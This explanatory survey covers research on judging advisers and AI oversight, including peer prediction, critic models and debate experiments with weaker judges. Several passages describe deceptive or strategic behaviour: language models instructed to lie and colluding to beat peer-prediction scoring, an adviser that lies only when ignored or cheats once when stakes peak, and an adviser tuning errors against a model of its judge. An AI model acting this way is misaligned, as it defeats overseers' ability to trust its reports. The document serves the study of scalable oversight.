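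An adviser's track record also has to be long if luck plays a large part in the results. It takes about 265 results to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. Ruling out rare failures can take even more. If 1% of an adviser's recommendations are bad, there is a 5% chance that 300 in a row will be good.

These calculations assume that the adviser behaves the same way throughout. An adviser that plans to cheat once, when the stakes are highest, can build the same record as an honest adviser until then. People do build credibility deliberately. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber, a leader with private information about the returns on a joint investment advised followers whether to invest. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. Leaders passed up some chances to recommend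 investments that might have profited them, and this made followers more likely to take their later recommendations.

### How far people follow advice

In a common type of experiment on advice, participants estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. Someone who first estimates the distance between two cities at 600 km, sees an adviser's estimate of 800 km and settles on 680 km has moved 40% of the way to the adviser's figure, so psychologists say that the advice had a weight of 40%. Across 129 samples with 17,296 people, the average weight was 39%. It was 48% when the description of the adviser suggested good advice, and 32% when it suggested poor advice.

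The best weight to give the adviser's estimate is 50% if the two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, and higher if the adviser is better. If the participant's errors are typically three times as large as the adviser's, the best weight is 90%, and a participant who uses 40% ends up with errors almost twice as large as if they had adopted the adviser's estimate. People who discounted a superhuman adviser as they discount each other would therefore lose much of the benefit, but they would also move only 40% of the way towards a false estimate. Many decisions, such as which chess move to play, don't allow this kind of compromise.

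An adviser can also gain influence by sounding sure. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 participants estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had an adviser who they believed had seen full-body pictures. The researchers had invented four advisers, who were about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and either always right or always wrong about the first five photographs. The wrong ones missed by roughly 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. For the last five, they did not learn it, and the adviser gave estimates without a confidence level.

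In this study, where people could check advisers' accuracy easily and for free, confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were wrong got low ratings for credibility. In a second study, information about accuracy was either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers were then influential whether or not they were right, and the more confident the adviser was, the less interest people had in buying performance data that could have undermined their trust.

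### An adviser who lies only when ignored

In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) set an honest adviser against a strategic one in seven experiments with 802 people. Over 20 rounds, participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a rack of 100 black and white balls. Each round, they first chose which of two computer-controlled advisers to follow. Both advisers then saw the same 75 balls, and each recommended a colour and gave a confidence level from 1 to 5. Participants bet on the colour their chosen adviser recommended, but they also saw the other adviser's recommendation, and then the result.

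The honest adviser always recommended the colour it had seen more of. The strategic adviser did the same if the participant had chosen it or if more than three-quarters of the balls it saw were one colour. Otherwise, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. In the least predictable version of the game, 15 of the 20 racks held 50 balls of each colour, so on those racks the dishonest recommendation was as likely to be right as the honest one.

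The analysis treats the first choice as a guess, with a 50% chance of picking either adviser, and estimates how the odds changed from round to round. Converted into probabilities, the trends in the least predictable version imply roughly these chances of choosing the strategic adviser in the last round:

| Who chose the adviser | Number | Chance in round 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, pilot | 28 | 68% (55–82%) |
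| Individuals, paid for each win | 40 | 87% (79–93%) |
| Individuals, flat fee | 35 | 68% (55–79%) |
| Individuals, paid for each win, repeat | 45 | 55% (45–68%) |
| Majority vote of five, laboratory | 30 groups | 76% (64–85%) |
| Majority vote of up to five, online | 25 groups | 87% (79–93%) |
| Pairs who had to agree | 50 pairs | 72% (64–79%) |

The strategic adviser had an advantage in all seven experiments, but in the repeat the interval includes 50%, so that result could be chance. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the repeat used the same game and payment as an experiment that produced one of the largest effects. Voting and discussion didn't remove the advantage. It was generally smaller when the racks were more lopsided, because the strategic adviser then had fewer opportunities to lie.

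Participants were most likely to switch advisers when they had lost a bet and the adviser they had ignored had recommended the winning colour. While they followed the honest adviser, the strategic one recommended the other colour, so each loss gave them this reason to switch. Once they had switched, both advisers recommended the same colour, so a loss made neither look better than the other. Suppose people never switch after a win, but switch after 30% of losses when the advisers agreed and after 60% when they disagreed. If half of all bets lose, people leave the strategic adviser in 15% of the rounds they spend with it and the honest one in 30%, so in the long run they spend two-thirds of their time with the strategic adviser.

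Kurvers and colleagues had predicted this strategy from a mathematical model of the game. In the model, the client gives each adviser a weight. After each round, the client multiplies each weight by the square of the probability that the adviser gave to the winning colour, then rescales the weights to total 100%. Suppose the favoured adviser has a weight of 80% and gives black a 55% chance, but white wins. If the ignored adviser made the same forecast, the weights stay at 80% and 20%. If the ignored adviser said white was certain, its weight rises to 55% and the client switches to it. If black had won, the ignored adviser would have lost its remaining weight, but the client was already following the other adviser.

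Checking the advice in this game was very easy, since everyone saw the winning colour. But when the odds were close to even, participants could learn almost nothing from 20 results about which adviser was better. They also didn't lose money by switching to the strategic adviser, because it told the truth once they had chosen it. The experiments therefore show how an adviser can win influence but don't measure how much harm it can do afterwards. Kurvers and colleagues also note that human advisers in earlier versions of the game used a milder strategy: when ignored, they exaggerated their confidence instead of contradicting the evidence.

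### When the buyer never finds out

Goldman gives car repairs as an example of expertise that a novice can verify, because anyone can see that the car runs again. A running car shows that the mechanic did enough, but the mechanic may also have billed for work the car didn't need. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning that buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. Researchers can measure how often sellers take advantage of this by sending in customers whose needs the researchers already know.

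In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and more than a quarter recommended treatment. In *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the shop knew an insurer would pay. The difference came mainly from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

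Sellers also adapt their fraud to what the customer doesn't know. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers in Athens took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route, and manipulated the bills of those who seemed not to know the local tariffs. Weak evaluators have most reason to fear deliberately chosen flaws like these, and the drivers who chose them knew only slightly more than a local passenger.

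A second opinion can expose needless treatment if the second expert judges independently. If a quarter of dentists would recommend the same needless filling, two chosen at random would both recommend it about 6% of the time. But the patient has to pay for another examination, and a second dentist who expects to do the filling has the same motive to recommend it as the first. Paying one person to diagnose and another to treat removes this motive, but it may also leave the diagnostician with little reason to be thorough, and the two could still agree to share the profits.

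Making sellers legally liable for solving the customer's problem stops them from doing too little, but not from doing too much. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports that liability made trade much more efficient in a laboratory market. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received made little difference, as did letting sellers build a reputation. A reputation is weak evidence if past customers couldn't tell whether the seller had cheated them.

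### Ranking advisers by who predicts whom

Peer prediction is meant to rank advisers without checking their answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The idea is that someone who knows more can predict what a less informed person will say, but not the other way round.

When Qiu and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they used a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The people who set this question for the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, got it wrong.

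Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will say 3 too. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so a judge who knows no geometry can use the rule to rank her as the stronger reasoner.

The rule assumes that Alice and Bob are honest, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know. Without those assumptions, it is easy to game. Alice could predict Bob's answer honestly and give a random number as her own, which Bob could not predict. A crank who knows the standard view and rejects it would also do well, since few people can predict what a crank will say.

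To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues introduce a third party, Carol, and stop asking Alice for predictions. Carol estimates how likely Bob's answer is before and after reading Alice's, and Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If her answer raises Carol's estimate from 20% to 60%, she scores about 1.1. If it misleads Carol and the estimate drops to 10%, she scores about −0.7. Alice and Bob take turns in each role, and Carol earns points for accurate estimates. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, nobody gains by being the only one to lie, and no other stable arrangement gives higher scores than honesty. If beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately when the group is large and its members' beliefs are drawn from the same population.

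Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they hid from the scoring system. They instructed some of the models to deceive. A small model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction tended to work better as this size gap grew, and still worked when the other models were over 100 times larger than the judge. They suggest this is because a weak judge can't work out one model's answer alone, so it depends more on a second model, and it matters more whether that second model is honest.

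But the results varied a lot. When an honest copy of a model was compared with a deceptive copy, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models were used (chance is 50%). Across subjects, the correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, about 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the best correlation between score and correctness was 0.19, with a Carol of half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A judge of seven billion parameters that graded the answers directly reached 0.24, so direct grading may still be better when a judge that size is available and trustworthy.

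Peer prediction also worked in training. Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, with a model about one-sixtieth of its size as Carol. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost.

Collusion is a harder problem. With a Carol of seven billion parameters and four other models, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. A much smaller Carol resisted collusion better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The proof covers one deceptive model at a time, but several superhuman advisers trained in similar ways might well tell similar lies.

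The method has another weakness that matters more as advisers improve. If Alice knows something that neither Bob nor Carol knows, revealing it won't help Carol predict Bob's answer, so Alice gets no reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they aren't satisfied with this solution. A chess engine that has found a winning rook move no human would consider can predict with fair confidence that none of the humans in the group has found it.

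## Experiments on people grading AI answers, alone and with critiques

Most people who use AI advice have one adviser and no way to score it against others. They read the answer, perhaps ask a few questions, and decide whether to believe it. Bowman and colleagues studied this situation in 2022 in the first sandwiching experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong, and they could question it however they liked. The figures for each task come from four people, who answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

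| | Specialist exam questions | Questions about a long story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model raised people's accuracy by 28 percentage points on the story questions and by 18 on the exam questions. This may be because its answers about the story were easier to check. People didn't have time to read the story, but they could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it. On the exam questions they had nothing to search, so they asked about each option in a separate conversation and looked for inconsistencies. But the model also outperformed unaided people by more on the story questions, so people could have gained more there without checking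 anything.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that some of the success came from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. Suppose people knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options. They would score 57% alone. If they instead copied a model that was right on 57% of the questions they didn't know, they would score about 76%, slightly more than they actually did, without ever detecting a mistake. This estimate is generous, since questions that are hard for people are probably hard for the model too. The strategy also becomes less useful as models get better at questions people can already answer.

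Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people had little knowledge to contribute. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model answered three of the four correctly. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

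When the model's answer was wrong, participants still got the question right in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. So they caught the error through questioning in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

### Professionals who get wrong advice

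Experts have more knowledge to help them catch an adviser's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience apparently did more than make them distrust every suggestion, because they did no worse than the inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was right.

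Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from the chatbot GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

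Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the second group was right on about 62% of the cases with errors. Every doctor had taken the course and could see AI advice, so the trial can't show how much the course helped or how the doctors would have done alone.

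*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the unaided accuracy of 46 dermatology doctors, but it used an AI system's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw the system's answer with its sources and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. On the 192 questions that three doctors each assessed, the system was right about seven times in eight, so the doctors would probably have done better by always copying its answer.

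Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an AI diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these cases and were right in 96% of those, but they were right in only 32% of the cases where they rejected it. Professors accepted it in 66% of their disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents, but even professors were right in only 42% of the cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

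Experts and people with more self-confidence usually resist wrong advice better, according to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Experts may also gain less from right advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

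Programmers can also miss flaws that don't show when a program runs. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers write security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot. The researchers planted no errors. Copilot helped developers write code that worked, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure.

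### Not checking, and checking without success

A person who accepts a wrong answer may not have checked it (over-reliance) or may have checked it and missed the flaw (inability). More time or better incentives might fix over-reliance but would do little for inability. The two are often hard to tell apart. For example, the developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot. This looks like over-reliance, but they couldn't write secure code without Copilot either, so more checking might not have helped.

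Recchia and colleagues made over-reliance less likely in a second study. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, researching each question online for about 20 minutes, and recorded their screens. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

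When GPT-4's answer was wrong, according to experts, at least one suggestion on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. After their research, the freelancers generally became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A later group of participants got a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but did no better than 75%. The researchers didn't assign people to the earlier and later groups at random, but the result suggests that lack of effort wasn't the main problem.

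The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study also checked the system's sources, since they had to rate whether each one supported its answer. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Doctors abandoned their own answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the wrong answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Checking the sources therefore protected them in some cases and may have misled them in others. But the ratings may partly be a result of persuasion, since a doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing might have read its sources more generously.

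Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the two problems more cleanly by showing different groups different parts of an AI assistant's work. Participants judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, the assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant was least sure and was right only about 60% of the time.

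When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62% without help. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. They had the same quotations, so their extra mistakes came from over-reliance on the assistant rather than a lack of evidence.

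The best kind of help also depended on how much practice people had. Unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in the last. By then, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and showing people everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by using the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and a vote among people who had quotations when it was low. The assistant alone scored 87.7%. The combination did better because people outperformed the assistant on the low-confidence sentences. With a superhuman adviser, there may be no group of low-confidence cases on which people do better, or the adviser's confidence may be high when it is wrong.

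### Critics

A critic points out possible flaws, so the judge doesn't have to search the whole answer for them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to write critiques of such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model criticised the summary for not mentioning that the setting is a video game.

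People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The researchers had also asked people to write some deliberately misleading summaries, and critiques helped judges find the intended flaw in these 50% more often. This gain is relative, so if judges caught 30% of the intended flaws alone, they would catch 45% with critiques and still miss more than half.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to critique, but they also wrote more helpful critiques, and their ability to find flaws in their own work kept up with the growing difficulty of finding them. Saunders and colleagues were less encouraged when they compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could explain the flaw, because they found no clear sign that explanation was catching up as models grew. A critic may therefore detect that something is wrong without being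 able to give the judge anything to check, like Bob in the argument about a thousand ranges of factors.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested AI critics on computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. They then trained a critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that contractors rated highly. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, reviewed the same programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught far more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

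The human reviewers had both problems described above. They made fewer comments than the models, and some lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular software library. McAleese and colleagues thought the short reviews were the bigger problem.

But the critics also invented problems that weren't there, and did so much more often than people. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to hit a real bug and also more likely to make a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by having CriticGPT draft many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

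quality score + bonus × number of comments.

A bigger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training a model.

In the same study, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who had no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

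A reviewer would therefore have to read about 100 answers flagged by the critic to find 24 bad ones, or about 400 answers without the critic. The critic's complaints about the other 76 flagged answers would be false or too minor to matter much. The true share of bad answers among the 100 could be lower than 24%, because reviewers who read a critique may believe a problem the critic invented.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviews by people alone.

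Later work has added another layer, so that people judge critiques of critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than the models at solving the problems. But on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, people who critiqued a small model's answers reached 53% accuracy, compared with 46% for the answers. People who critiqued the model's critiques reached 56%, compared with about 48% for the critiques. The gains are modest, and some may come from seeing more attempts at the same problem. People also grew more confident at each level.

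A critic can still miss a flaw that takes outside knowledge to spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short programs with one planted bug each. One program was supposed to call for aircraft maintenance after a certain number of flying hours or a certain number of flights, whichever came first, but it waited for both. The code looks correct to a reader who doesn't know the rule. Detection rates for bugs of this kind ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the reviewer and on how much of the rule a reader could infer from the code. Each experiment used only five programs, so the exact rates are unreliable.

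The judge may not be able to check the critique either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One thought a criticism of a paper's code seemed correct, but hadn't read all of the code and couldn't be certain. Another reported checking several criticisms with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That may well be more reliable than the scientist's own reading, but it means one AI system was checking another's criticism of a human's work.

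### Planted errors and chosen ones

Researchers who plant an error know what and where it is, so they can count how often people miss it. Errors already found in real AI output are a poor substitute, because they are by definition the ones that people can find. McAleese and colleagues used both kinds and found that the inserted bugs were harder to spot and usually more serious. But the inserted bugs differed from the mistakes language models naturally make, and the programs were short. Real bugs can be spread over many lines, with no single place for a critic to point to, and the study tested none of these.

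Researchers can plant errors that resemble those a hostile adviser would choose. The contractors who inserted bugs could test them against a critic, and the researchers asked them to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and the research team. A capable adviser could similarly test its errors against a model of its human judge, making thousands of attempts.

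The person who plants an error understands it, however subtle it is. A low catch rate is therefore more informative than a high one, as with other tasks that experts can check.

Researchers also tend to plant an error in one recommendation and leave the rest unchanged. A capable adviser could change its supporting reasons to fit the error and defend it when questioned. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, many of the people who caught the model's mistakes did so because the model contradicted itself. The researchers doubt that people could catch a competent deceiver this way.

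Finally, planted errors are common in these experiments. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and the doctors in Pakistan for three of six cases. People might miss a larger share of errors if they were rarer, as in the image-search studies, but testing this would require a very large experiment. If one recommendation in a thousand were bad, researchers would need about 100,000 to get 100 bad ones.

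## Debate experiments with weaker judges

A critic's objection helps a judge only if the judge can tell whether it is right. Proponents of debate hope that each side will look for objections the judge can check, because those are the ones that win. Since 2022, researchers have tested this with both people and language models as judges. In the experiments below, the researchers did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts.

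### One debate and one consultancy

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give the example of a science fiction story about an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The question asks for the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

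Under the rules that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a debate on this question would go roughly like this:

1. The judge, who can't read the story, sees the question and both answers and gives each a probability, usually close to 50%.
2. Two debaters, who can read the whole story, each write an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of these can be quotes, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine. One debater quotes the ship's machine on how displeased its masters would be with damaged passengers. The other quotes the same line and argues that only bounty hunters would care about that.
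3. The judge updates the probabilities and either ends the debate or asks for more, such as a passage that mentions bounty hunters.
4. The debaters reply in turn. The first quotes a line in which the machine explains that its masters want to question and examine the passengers. The second has no passage about bounty hunters to offer, and quotes one that shows the ship is a trap.
5. The last two steps repeat until the judge has heard enough.

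In a consultancy, the judge talks to a single consultant, who has to defend an answer picked at random. The judge knows the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. The consultant can write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text in each round as in a debate. A consultant defending the bounty hunters as the answer would quote the line about damaged passengers and leave out the one about questioning them. The judge can ask who the masters are, but doesn't know which passage to ask for.

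The judge's score in both set-ups is the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. After two extra rounds, a judge who assigns 90% to the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who assigns it 10% scores about −3.42. A judge who stops at once with 50% scores −1. This rule rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when another round is unlikely to change it.

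### Debates about a hidden story

The earliest experiments gave judges access to a story but too little time to read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw short passages that writers had chosen to support each answer, and a third group saw the passages and the writers' arguments. The workers did best with the passages and no arguments.

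The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment and gave judges up to five minutes, with the option to abstain. Although showing people where to look had helped them, the arguments did not. Judges were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72–73% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

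Michael and colleagues did not let the judges read the story. The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, most of them on its debate team. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but the judges were always human.

| | Human debaters | GPT-4 as debater |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one, probably because it lied so badly that they could tell which side it was on. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safe only because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judge.

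Under the experiment's scoring rule, human debate was the only setting in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stating 50% at the start. They averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between models could help too. They used stories from the same collection, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters.

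| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge that guessed and one that read the story. Human judges who saw only a few quotes from the debates came close to the accuracy of people who had read the story.

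Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. They had one model write as many as 16 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where a single model argues for an answer with no opponent to respond. In debates, both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the right answer gained more. In consultancies, the selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones.

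In both studies, debate judges often chose the wrong answer because the debater with the right answer overlooked good evidence. Michael and colleagues found this in 46% of the mistaken verdicts. Better debaters would overlook less evidence, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

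### Access to the text or skill

The judges in these experiments could understand every sentence of the story and only needed someone to show them the relevant ones. Khan and colleagues point out that their judges and debaters differed only in access to information, and that the results depend on the highlighted quotes. Without those quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

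By contrast, a club player considering an engine's rook move can see every piece, so the engine has no information about the board that the player lacks. But the engine can calculate what will follow from the move, and showing the player part of the board wouldn't close that gap.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap, using language models in every role. In three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could read the article the questions were about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

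When the article was hidden from them, most judges did better with debate than without help, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But every judge did even better when it could read the article. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks in this group, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate helped so little partly because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge arguments.

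Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a weak and unrealistic baseline. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it thinks is right. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the same choice, judges rejected far more wrong answers but also somewhat more right ones.

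These changes can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Suppose a judge in open consultancy accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and adding an opponent lowers these figures to 88% and 50%. If 84% of answers are right, the judge's accuracy only falls from 83% to 82%, but the judge accepts 8 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 13.

### When a critic helps a judge who sees everything

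In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. The researchers knew which solutions were correct because they could run the programs against tests and compare the puzzle answers with the official ones.

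They scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. Each verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") first gets its own F1 score:

The F1 score for a verdict is 2 × (number of times the judge correctly gave it) ÷ (number of times the judge gave it + number of cases where it was the correct verdict).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for bad and good recommendations. In the earlier example, the judge reviewed 100 recommendations, of which 5 were bad, and flagged 22, including 3 of the bad ones. The F1 for bad recommendations is 6 ÷ (22 + 5), or 22%, and the F1 for good ones is 152 ÷ (78 + 95), or 88%, so the judge's macro-F1 is 55%. A judge who accepted everything would have higher overall accuracy (95% rather than 79%) but F1 scores of 0% and 97%, for a lower macro-F1 of 49%.

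The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some of their own checking, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solved alone | Gain (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
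| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains on the first three pairings were statistically significant, but the last two results are consistent with no effect. The capability gap doesn't explain the difference, because the first and fourth pairings have almost the same gap in problem-solving, about nine points, and debate helped only the first.

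Verification asymmetry doesn't explain the results either, because it was present in all five pairings and the critic still didn't help every judge. In each pairing, the strong model was better at judging solutions than at producing them. The strong models solved roughly 60–74% of the problems but judged solutions with 76–91% accuracy.

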